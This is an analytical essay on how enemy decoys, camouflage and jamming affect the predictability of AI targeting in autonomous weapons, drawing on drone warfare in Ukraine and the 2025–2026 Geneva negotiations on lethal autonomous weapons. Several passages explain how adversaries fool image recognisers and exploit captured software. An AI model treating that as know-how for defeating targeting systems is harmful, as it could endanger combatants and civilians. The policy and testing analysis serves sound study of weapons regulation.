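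Against an enemy that uses decoys and jamming, the level of predictability and understandability a system attains varies with the enemy's effort. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Russische Truppen sollen KI-Drohnen mit Puppen in Uniform täuschen*, the Ukrainian steel company Metinvest had supplied 250 decoy guns and radars by August 2023, and Ukraine's air force chief later said that Russian missiles had hit replicas of Patriot systems and aircraft. A missile that destroys a replica in an empty field is wasted, but near houses the same mistake could kill people, so the required level still depends on where the system is used.

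Camouflage can harm civilians even though it only makes a weapon overlook its targets. Near the town with 100 civilian vehicles for each armoured one, about two in three vehicles the recogniser flagged were civilian. If camouflage cuts its detection of armoured vehicles from 95 to 30 per cent, that share rises to 87 per cent, because the recogniser flags fewer armoured vehicles and just as many civilian ones.

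A capable state may capture working copies of an AI system, study them for months, and save what it learns for the most important battle. The system's record can then look excellent until every copy fails on the same day. The required level of predictability and understandability also rises, because a failure is likely to do more harm when the enemy chooses when it happens. A crew can repair a ship's gun that fails during a drill, but they may lose the ship if the gun fails as the main attack arrives.

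### Average and worst-case error

Suppose a recogniser misreads 1 per cent of scenes, more or less at random, when no enemy is interfering. An enemy who can identify and recreate those scenes can ensure that the recogniser is shown little else, which pushes the error rate towards 100 per cent with the same software. The 1 per cent is the average error, and the rate near 100 per cent is the worst-case error.

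Most enemies will achieve something in between. Let q be the average error, s the share of encounters in which the enemy has arranged the scene, and c the chance that an arranged scene fools the system. The error rate in the field is

(1 − s) × q + s × c

If the system errs in 1 per cent of ordinary encounters (q = 0.01), an enemy who arranges one encounter in ten to cause an error, and succeeds nine times out of ten, raises the overall error rate to almost 10 per cent. An enemy who arranges half of the encounters, with the same success rate, raises it to about 45 per cent. Cutting q to 0.001 barely lowers either figure, because nearly all the errors come from the arranged encounters.

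Fog can also multiply a munition's errors, but how often fog occurs does not depend on the munition's weaknesses, so testers can run trials in fog and count the errors. With an enemy, s and c depend on other people's decisions. Even a long run of trials without errors does not predict how the munition will perform when an enemy looks for the rare scenes that the trials missed.

In *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons* (2019), Avin and Amadae trace part of the problem to machine learning. Developers can inspect a learning algorithm, but they cannot scrutinise the behaviour it produces as closely as hand-written rules. Researchers had shown that an adversary can craft inputs that reliably make a trained model go wrong, and as of 2019 nobody had found a robust solution. Security engineers often protect a computer by restricting its functions and inputs, but a system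 that has to perceive a battlefield and act by itself needs many of both. Greater autonomy therefore tends to give an enemy more to exploit.

An enemy cannot always cause the worst case. Some of the misread scenes may depend on sunlight or luck, and others may cost more to recreate than the munition is worth. Avin and Amadae consider no computer system perfectly secure and say that security works by making attacks too costly or risky. For a cheap munition facing a poor enemy, planners may therefore reasonably use a figure fairly close to the average. But a rich state has good reason to study another's early-warning software for years, so planners should assume the worst case for that software. Avin and Amadae add that systems serving both nuclear and conventional forces, such as some satellites, often receive less security scrutiny because people do not think of them as nuclear.

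A recogniser that nobody can explain may baffle an enemy for a while, but an enemy with a captured copy can experiment on it, and owners who do not understand it will be slow to notice what the enemy has found. *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita about reporting by The New York Times, describes how Ukrainian specialists read the terrain images and code in an unencrypted module from a Russian drone. They concluded that its makers had trained it to recognise and attack certain objects, including propane tanks. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the American think tank CSIS, reports that Ukrainian developers encrypt their software for this reason, since rivals can copy a drone's hardware within weeks.

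Engineers need to understand a system better when it will face a capable state than when fog is the only difficulty, because they have to find the system's weaknesses before the enemy does.

### Predictable to the user and to the enemy

If a crew can foresee what its weapon will do, the enemy may be able to foresee it too. Small Wars Journal's *OODA Loops in Cyberspace*, which applies the strategist John Boyd's model of decision-making to computer defence, describes a similar drawback of rehearsed responses, which let a defender move very efficiently from observation to action but make the defender predictable.

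Suppose a base has a northern and a southern approach, and a gun that can guard only one of them each night. An attacker fails on the guarded approach and gets through on the other. If the gun always guards the north, the attacker learns this, comes from the south and succeeds every time.

Now suppose software chooses at random each night and guards the north with probability g. An attacker from the north gets through with probability 1 − g, and one from the south with probability g. Attackers who know g will take the better of the two, so the defender should make the better one as poor as possible. That happens when the two are equal:

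1 − g = g, so g = 1/2

The attacker then gets through half the time from either side, even after reading the defender's rulebook. The defender only has to keep that night's draw secret.

When a breach on one approach would do more damage, the gun should guard that approach more often. Suppose a breach in the south does three times as much damage as one in the north, and the gun guards the north with probability g. The expected loss is (1 − g) × 1 from a northern attack and g × 3 from a southern one. These are equal when g is 1/4, so the gun should guard the south three nights in four, for an expected loss of 0.75. If a fair coin decided where the gun went, the attacker would go south and the expected loss would be 1.5.

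If a gun is set to guard either the north or the south at random, neither the enemy nor the commander can predict which way it will point. But the commander knows that it will fire only at objects above a set speed and never outside the marked zone. Randomisation reduces some operational predictability, which the enemy could exploit, but preserves predictability of effects, which protects civilians. This works only if each option is acceptable by itself. If shots to the south could fall on a village, the commander has to justify guarding the south as though someone had ordered it.

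The enemy can predict the limits as well as the user can. Suppose the gun may never fire along a third approach, which passes over a town. An attacker who knows the rule will come that way every time, however the gun divides its nights between north and south. Randomisation helps only among the options that the limits leave open, so the defender needs some other way of guarding the third approach. Armies already accept this kind of disadvantage, because any enemy can learn from the law of war what a law-abiding force will not do. *Exploring Predictability in Armed Conflict* (2020) models war as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In such a game neither side would have a reason to publish a limit, but the limit protects the people in the town, who are not players, whichever side wins.

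Randomness also makes a weapon harder for its own crew to supervise. A gun that has jammed facing north looks the same as one that has randomly picked north several nights in a row. If the gun picks between two equally likely directions each night, it will pick north ten times in a row about once in 1,000 times, so a crew relying on the pattern alone might need more than a week to be sure of a fault. The system should show the crew each choice and keep a record for investigators.

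Choosing the approach at random does not help if the recogniser has a weakness that the attacker can exploit from either side. The defender could switch at random between two recognisers, which would bring the attacker's chance of success back to one in two, but only if the recognisers have no weakness in common. That is hard to establish when nobody can explain how either one works.

Randomisation therefore largely removes the tension for decisions such as where and when to patrol, if several options are equally safe. It helps much less where the enemy can use a limit on the system's actions for protection or exploit an error that the system always makes.

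### Jamming and the last stretch in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine fly huge numbers of small attack drones by radio, with pilots watching video from the drone's camera. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, Reuters, 2025) reported that devices that cut this connection had become ubiquitous at the front. One response is terminal guidance, in which the pilot marks a target on the screen and software keeps the drone flying towards it after the link fails. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, calls the function quite useful because operators often lose the signal shortly before impact (El HuffPost, *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*). Mother Jones reported that by November 2026, AI was taking control of many drones for the last 500 metres.

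CSIS estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful drone attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, so one or two drones can do a job that used to take eight or nine. The estimate comes partly from interviews with Ukrainian officers and manufacturers, who use or make these systems, but the gain is large enough to explain why armies want them.

Jamming also lowers the required level, by making the alternative worse. Suppose that success with the self-guided munition scores 10 and a harmful mistake scores −90, and that without jamming a hand-flown drone succeeds 80 per cent of the time and otherwise crashes harmlessly. The drone then scores 8 on average, so the munition must behave properly at least 98 per cent of the time to be worth using. If jamming cuts the drone's success rate to 15 per cent, its average score falls to 1.5 and the munition's threshold falls to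 about 92 per cent. Jamming therefore makes a less predictable weapon look reasonable, although each mistake would harm the civilians on the road as much as before.

Jamming also changes the form of human control, and with it the quality that the user needs most.

| Situation | Who chooses the target | What the user mainly needs |
|---|---|---|
| The link lasts until impact | The pilot, who can still break off | A clear, current picture |
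| The link fails after the pilot marks a target | The pilot, who can no longer break off | Confidence that the drone will stay on the same object and that little will change around it |
| The drone searches an area without a link | The software | Knowledge of what could trigger the drone in that area, and of the harm it could do |

In the second situation, the pilot's judgement has to stay valid for the rest of the flight. CSIS reports that the range at which software can lock on has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and 2 kilometres in the best conditions. At an illustrative 25 metres a second, the drone would fly without human control for 12, 40 or 80 seconds. Little usually changes on a road in 12 seconds, but in 80 seconds a bus can come round a corner and stop beside the target.

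Longer ranges also make the second situation harder to distinguish from the third. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Pavlov and Hunder that the guidance system has its own memory of cars and motorcycles, and that it adjusts to the vehicle if he places his mark from 2 or 3 kilometres away. This is only a convenience when there is one car on the road, but if two are close together, the software may be selecting between them.

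Some pilots prefer to keep the link by flying drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. These need no radio, so jamming does not affect them, though the cable restricts where they can fly. A pilot interviewed by Euromaidan Press, a Ukrainian news site, expected fibre-optic drones to become more common. He called the AI targeting that his unit had tried "raw, unfinished tech". It had trouble with moving targets, such as a vehicle on rough ground.

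It is hard to tell from outside which form of control applies to the American-made Hornet drone. RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* describes reports that an operator selects an object, which AI may have flagged, and the drone then attacks it by itself. Some experts suggest that the Hornet could select and attack targets without an operator. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology programme, said that a human always authorises the strike. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, cites a defence source who said that Ukraine had used that many in three months, mostly with AI guidance and targeting. Some of the roads where Ukraine has struck trucks also carry civilian traffic. If one person oversees several Hornets at once, that person may approve each strike after only a brief check.

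Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that a munition may shift between attacks that a person authorises and attacks that AI carries out, depending on the mission, so a label such as "human-in-the-loop" describes it poorly. An enemy that jams the link partly decides when this shift happens. An army should therefore set the requirement for the loosest form of control that the enemy can force on the weapon. Alternatively, engineers can make the weapon abandon the attack when the link fails, but the army then loses the drone. Terminal guidance lets the attack continue but shifts some risk to anyone who comes near the target in the last seconds.

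*Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reports a Ukrainian adviser's warning that these drones now rely less on satellite signals, which Ukraine can jam. Matching the ground to stored images could make a drone more predictable in one respect, because a software limit on where it can fly could keep working under jamming. However, the match may fail where snow or shelling has changed the landscape.

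A Russian attack on 6 July 2026 seems to fit the third situation. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which also draws on The New York Times, the drone killed three people when it exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had sent it to the station, but Ukrainian commanders and the experts who examined the wreckage concluded that its AI then chose the exact target, probably the propane tanks. The drone hit the wall of a neighbouring building instead. Rzeczpospolita explains that the lack of a control antenna would not prove that the AI chose the target, since the drone could have followed a preset route. The stored code is stronger evidence. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, said that if the findings hold, these would be the first documented civilian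 deaths from a Russian drone of this kind.

If they hold, more accurate software would probably not have spared anyone, because an explosion at the propane tanks could have killed more people. The operators needed to foresee the effects of attacking a petrol station in a city, and they could have done so without knowing anything about the recogniser.

### How long a test result lasts

In June 2026, Russian military trucks appeared in black-and-white stripes, apparently to confuse the image-recognition AI on Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL that the trucks no longer looked like the images the AI had learned from. Developers would have to retrain it on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles, and Russia could then change the pattern again. One truck already had swirls instead of stripes. UNN's *Russians have begun placing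 soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* reports that in November Russian troops began to place uniformed mannequins at fake firing positions along the roads, but that there is no reliable data on whether this works. There are no published results for the stripes either, so these cases show how quickly an enemy tries new tactics but not how much those tactics affected the drones' error rate.

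This supports a strong argument against fixed levels. A test result showing that a munition is right 99 times in 100 holds only for the enemy as it was on the day of the test. An enemy who adapts will make that result outdated, perhaps within weeks, so a minimum level set in a treaty or a manual would soon guarantee nothing.

The argument is right about the attained level, but the required level does not expire in the same way, because a bus full of people deserves the same protection however the enemy changes the markings on its trucks. The evidence that the weapon still meets the minimum does expire, and the natural response is to test again. Reviewers could give each result an expiry date and cancel it early when the enemy changes something that matters. Frequent updates are already normal in Ukraine, where, according to CSIS, firms train small models on small datasets so that they can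 retrain them quickly.

Tests have to be repeated whenever the enemy changes, though. Suppose the enemy changes its appearance every 30 days and testers can run 100 trials a day. They need three days to show that the error rate is below 1 in 100, so that result is current for the other 27. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes all 30 days, and by then the enemy has changed again. Noticing the change and retraining the model also take time. The uses that could do the most harm need the strongest evidence, which is also the most likely to be out of date before it is complete.

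The Australian Army Research Centre describes the ability to design, field, adapt and counter uncrewed systems rapidly as central to effectiveness in battle. A force that can retrain a model in a week will be tempted to skip a month of testing, particularly if the old model has stopped finding targets.

The new trials also have to include civilian vehicles. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that a model trained on military buses should not extend what it has learned to school buses. Suppose engineers broaden the recogniser until it again finds 95 per cent of the disguised vehicles, but it now wrongly flags 4 per cent of civilian vehicles instead of 2. Near the town, civilian vehicles would then make up four in five of those it flags, up from two in three. Testers who counted only the military vehicles would miss this increase and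 conclude that the recogniser had fully recovered.

Ordinary trials measure the average error. When the adversary is a capable state, some testers must also play the enemy and search for the worst case. Avin and Amadae recommend this kind of exercise for studying how machine learning affects nuclear risk. Even if a team finds no weakness in a month, a rival state may find one by searching for years.

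Until the new model passes its retest, commanders could require a person to choose each target, since Humphreys thinks people can easily see through the striped paint. People are not always the better check, though, because CSIS reports that software can see through some decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye. Where jamming prevents a person from choosing targets, commanders can shrink the search area or hold the weapon back.

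## The attempt to write a requirement in Geneva

Governments cannot renegotiate a treaty each time the enemy repaints its trucks, as testers can retest a recogniser, so a written requirement has to stay valid while weapons, enemies and battlefields change. Lawyers also have to be able to apply it. The GGE on LAWS spent three years trying to write such a requirement. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, so a single government can block any sentence.

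The group's mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This made agreement easier in one respect, because governments could discuss the content before deciding whether it would bind anyone. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a single draft, the rolling text, and revised it as they argued. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the successive versions. *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a series of United Nations transcripts, records the arguments of the final session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Speech-recognition software produced the transcripts, so they may differ slightly from the speakers' exact words.

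### The December 2025 draft

The GGE on LAWS draft of 18 December 2025 would ban the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as international humanitarian law requires "in the circumstances of their use". As with the ban the ICRC proposed, a weapon could pass this test in one place and fail it in another. The draft did not specify how much foresight the law requires, so a government that thinks it requires little could accept the ban and change almost nothing.

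The draft also called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to keep the use and effects of these weapons lawful. On its own, this phrase is as flexible as the "appropriate levels" of judgement in the American directive, and delegations were still debating its meaning in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on Autonomous Weapons Digs Into Details* (2025). The draft made it somewhat more specific by listing measures, including limits on targets, time and area. States should also ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time or that it can disable itself, and that it cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. The munition that begins to treat lorries as targets in its second hour would fail that last condition, however well it had performed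 in trials.

States "should" also ensure that the capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects of a weapon "are understood", through testing, realistic simulations and training. This was advice, unlike the ban on unforeseeable effects. The words predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability did not appear in it.

The draft combined one general test of effects with measures that states could adapt to each use. It did not sort weapons or missions into classes with different minimum requirements, the approach Amoroso and Tamburrini had proposed.

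### From "are understood" to "can be understood"

The four missing words returned in June 2026 and appeared in paragraph 39(c) of the draft report of 7 July, but that wording lasted less than two months.

| Version | Understanding | The four qualities |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling text, 18 December 2025 | States should ensure that the weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects "are understood" | None named |
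| Draft report, 7 July 2026 | Much the same | Targeting functions should be adequately predictable and reliable, and the weapon traceable and explainable |
| Chair's suggestions, 11 August 2026 | Much the same | "Adequately" removed, and effects as well as functioning should be predictable |
| Revised draft, 3 September 2026 | States should ensure that these things "can be understood" | Predictability, traceability and adequate reliability kept, explainability removed |
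| Report adopted on 4 September 2026, in the chair's summary | The use and anticipated effects "can be understood" | Not mentioned |

In den Bosch had deleted "adequately" in August because delegations found it ambiguous. At the session on 2 September, Türkiye objected that absolute predictability is not a realistic standard for systems that learn, and that the new sentence could be read literally as demanding a guarantee. France wanted "adequately" back because total explainability may be neither possible nor necessary. The United Nations transcript shows that Australia, Singapore and Japan supported France that afternoon. Norway thought that no one reading the sentence in good faith would take it to require certainty, but was willing to consider restoring the word. Several governments that supported the substance of the sentence therefore needed the vague adverb to accept it.

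Pakistan made the fullest case for all four words. It argued that people can judge a weapon's effects in advance only if the weapon is predictable and reliable, and that without traceability and explainability nobody can investigate an attack afterwards or hold anyone accountable for it. This division matches what a crew needs before launch and what an investigator needs after a wrong strike.

Other delegations objected to particular words. India was willing to work with "predictable" and "reliable", but said that "explainable" and "traceable" were not terms of humanitarian law and that nobody knew what they would mean for a weapon's design. The United Kingdom noted that none of the terms has a distinct legal meaning, though engineers and governments use them widely. It took traceability to mean the ability to reconstruct the data and decision logic behind an output, which is close to explainability,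 and suggested keeping only explainability. China wanted to delete "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable", citing respect for each country's jurisdiction and military circumstances. That would have left only reliability, which is the easiest of the four to test but differs from predictability, since a gun that jams on schedule is predictable but unreliable.

A speaker for Utrecht University argued that the paragraph mattered less than delegations supposed, because other provisions already covered most of it. The ban on effects that nobody can anticipate covered predictability, the provisions on testing and bias covered reliability, and the requirement that people understand a weapon covered explainability. Only traceability was not covered elsewhere, so the university proposed a sentence asking states to keep records, such as operational logs, from which they could reconstruct what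 a weapon did. The argument is persuasive about predictability but weaker about explainability, because a crew can understand that a recogniser fails in fog without anyone being able to say why it picked a particular bus.

The chair circulated his revision on 3 September and explained it that morning, according to the United Nations transcript. He said some delegations did not think the paragraph's terms were agreed in humanitarian law or had a shared interpretation, while many others considered the paragraph very important. He had tried to reconcile the two groups by clarifying what the terms required in this context. He also considered understanding difficult to ensure, so the text now asked states to ensure that a weapon "can be understood". The United States had proposed the same phrase the day before.

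The new phrase sets a lower standard. A state can meet it by buying a weapon with a good manual, even if the launch crew has not read it. The targeting software behind the Minab strike illustrates the difference, although it is not an autonomous weapon. Its limits could presumably be understood, but if the officials are right, some of the people who relied on it did not understand them. Earlier drafts also included training and understandable interfaces, which would narrow this gap if crews received them.

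On the afternoon of 3 September, Chile and Stop Killer Robots said they regretted the loss of explainability, according to the United Nations transcript. The loss may do limited damage, because on-screen explanations have a poor record of helping operators catch errors and, on the British reading of traceability, an investigator could still reconstruct the logic of an output. Testers would lose more, because they need to know what a recogniser responds to in order to decide which conditions to leave out of their trials.

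### The report of 4 September

The group adopted its report, numbered CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on 4 September. In den Bosch summarised it the following week for the committee preparing the Convention's five-yearly review. His speech is recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another machine-made transcript. By his account, the measures for reducing risk are based on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances "can be understood", and the text also requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law. He mentioned prohibitions without giving their wording, and did not mention predictability, reliability or traceability. Those three words were in the draft the day before adoption and may still be in the report, since a short speech about a long document would leave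 out many details.

In the September revision, the word "human" no longer came directly before "control". The revision also added "as feasible" to the paragraph on exercising judgement, and Sri Lanka objected that this could turn a legal duty into an operational preference. Stop Killer Robots thought the text still made clear that people exercise both control and judgement, but feared that governments would read the measures as options to choose from.

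In den Bosch also explained how the group understood its definition of an autonomous weapon, in a statement that the United Nations transcribed shortly before the report's adoption. The definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. It includes a weapon that chooses among a category of targets, such as armoured vehicles, but an attack on a particular formation that the attackers have themselves identified is a different case. Amoroso and Tamburrini made almost the same distinction between a salvo fired at one row of tanks and a missile searching a kill box. The requirement would therefore apply to the loitering munition over the town, but probably not to a Ukrainian drone that follows a truck its pilot has marked.

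### Six governments in their own terms

Russia's delegation said on 2 September that it did not understand exactly what predictability, traceability and explainability meant or how states would apply them. It offered to help define the terms but would not accept them undefined. This was a fair request, since the group had never agreed on definitions. After the group adopted the report, Russia welcomed it but told the preparatory committee that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. It regards human control as important for compliance with the law, but thinks each state should choose the forms and methods of that control.

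The United States objected that no rule of humanitarian law imposes an abstract duty to understand a weapon. It was prepared to use some of the terms if the text tied them to the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. It also accepted the ideas of anticipating and limiting effects, but opposed a separate ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate, arguing that existing prohibitions already cover them. If they do, writing the ban down would have little downside, except that a government might then have to argue about what the new words mean.

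Israel went further and wanted to delete "anticipated" from the ban. It argued that the law requires reasonable efforts to assess the expected harm from the information available, and that unexpected things often happen in battle. This accurately describes how the law treats surprises, but a crew that is surprised after a sound assessment has not used a weapon whose effects "cannot be anticipated". The ban concerns weapons for which no sound assessment is possible, and it does not demand certainty because it refers to what the law already requires.

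Türkiye asked for "should" in place of "must" in several paragraphs and for softer verbs than "ensure". It is not a party to Additional Protocol I and did not want to accept that treaty's obligations indirectly. Before joining the consensus, it put on record its understanding that the report creates no new obligations, that control and human judgement do not set a new legal standard, and that the group's work should not be a step towards a legally binding instrument.

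Austria wanted the group to clarify and develop the law for these weapons as well as restate it. It called the four qualities safeguards and thought the ban on unforeseeable effects fully reflected existing law. It considered the adopted report well below its expectations, because a few delegations had introduced changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental, and important paragraphs had been lost. It still wanted negotiations on a protocol to start from that report, and warned that another mandate only for discussion would not resolve anything.

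Switzerland described the September revision as a "minimum substantive basis" for going further. It proposed judging the text by whether it was legally sound and left existing obligations intact, whether it kept clear prohibitions of some systems and regulation of others, and whether it was robust enough to move beyond deliberation. The American delegation adopted these three criteria the same morning. It thought the text did well on the last two and needed work only on its legal accuracy.

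### Objections about context and objections to being bound

These positions mix two kinds of disagreement, and one way to separate them is to ask what change would satisfy each government. Australia, France, Japan and Singapore wanted "adequately" or "sufficiently" because the acceptable amount of unpredictability varies with the weapon and the setting, and a qualifier met that concern. India wanted familiar terms and offered concrete edits. Governments with such objections disagree about how to write a requirement.

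Russia had asked for clarity about the concepts, but its later statement shows that a definition would not have been enough, because it opposed new restrictions however clearly they were written. Türkiye's worry about absolute predictability was a drafting problem, and the revision of 3 September restored the word "adequately", at least for reliability. But Türkiye still refused to treat the report as a step towards a binding instrument, because that refusal came from a different concern.

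The position of the United States is harder to classify. Its delegation offered detailed alternative wording and praised the balance of the text, which suggests that obstruction was not its only aim. But much of its wording would have reduced the paragraphs to restating existing rules, and it opposed the move to treaty negotiations in November.

A government can reasonably refuse a new treaty because it believes that existing law is sufficient and that the treaty would bind only the states that obey it. That objection is separate from the claim that context makes a common minimum impossible to write. Austria and Brazil accepted a text full of references to context and still wanted to use it as the basis for negotiating binding rules. What the rule of proportionality requires also depends on the circumstances of each attack, yet the rule binds every army.

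The disagreement about "must" and "should" is therefore more revealing than the one about "adequately". The four qualities had only ever appeared with "should", so they were recommendations even in the July draft, as Norway pointed out to reassure the sceptics. If several military powers would not accept the four words even as advice, it would be harder still to write them into a treaty.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

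Support for negotiations had grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. By August 2026 there were over 70, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), including 66 parties to the Convention, just over half of all its parties. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relies on Reuters, reported that around 100 countries backed binding rules in November.

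Those numbers were not enough under the consensus rule. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that the Seventh Review Conference open negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents. The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a compromise under which governments will "elaborate" a possible agreement by 2028. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that governments did not commit to binding rules. Campaigners called the new mandate watered down.

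The compromise still goes beyond the old mandate. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group is to develop an instrument within two years and recommend its legal form. This could be a binding protocol, a possibility that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said remained open. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and pointed to an October resolution in a UN General Assembly committee, in which 163 states had called for negotiations. Opponents cannot block negotiations in the General Assembly, because it can decide by vote. But a treaty made there without them would not bind the armies most likely to use these weapons.

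### What the group has to write by 2028

The experts now have the words "can be understood", but they have not agreed who must be able to understand a weapon, or how well. They also lack definitions of the contested qualities. On 3 September, a speaker for Nottingham University offered a set that negotiators could start from. It defines traceability as recording, retaining and reconstructing a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour, and predictability as reliably anticipating its outputs, behaviour and performance "under foreseeable conditions of use". Definitions like these would answer Russia's stated objection and show whether Russia had others. Negotiators would also need to work on the phrase "foreseeable conditions", since enemies try to create conditions that nobody foresaw.

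Ireland argued that the group should go further than general principles, as the Convention has before. The Convention's amended Protocol II on mines contains technical specifications that general humanitarian law does not, including maximum failure rates in its technical annex. Of the anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, no more than 1 in 10 may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it, so that after 120 days no more than 1 in 1,000 still works as a mine.

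States have therefore already agreed on a number for how reliably a weapon must behave, in the same forum and under the same consensus rule. The precedent is limited, because the figures concern a timer and a battery, which work in much the same way wherever the mine is laid. The error rate of a target-recognition system changes with the traffic, the weather and how the enemy paints its vehicles. Negotiators could reasonably set figures for the parts of an autonomous weapon that resemble the mine's timer, such as the mechanism that ends the mission when time runs out. A figure for target recognition would mean little unless the text also specified the test conditions.

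States also still disagree about when the requirement applies. The December draft included a paragraph under which states would not make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that cannot be used lawfully. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, removed it in September because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Germany said for the record that it will raise the matter again. Without such a rule, the text would focus on the use of weapons, and much of the burden of recognising an unpredictable weapon would fall on its crew.

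The other dispute concerns changes to weapons already in service. The drafts called for a legal review of any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Russia wanted to delete this provision, and the United States proposed a narrower one that would apply when a change could make the weapon unlawful or alter the circumstances of its lawful use. New Zealand saw a problem with any threshold, since a state may have to review a modification to find out whether it is important enough to need a review. A force that retrains its recogniser monthly would face this problem each time.
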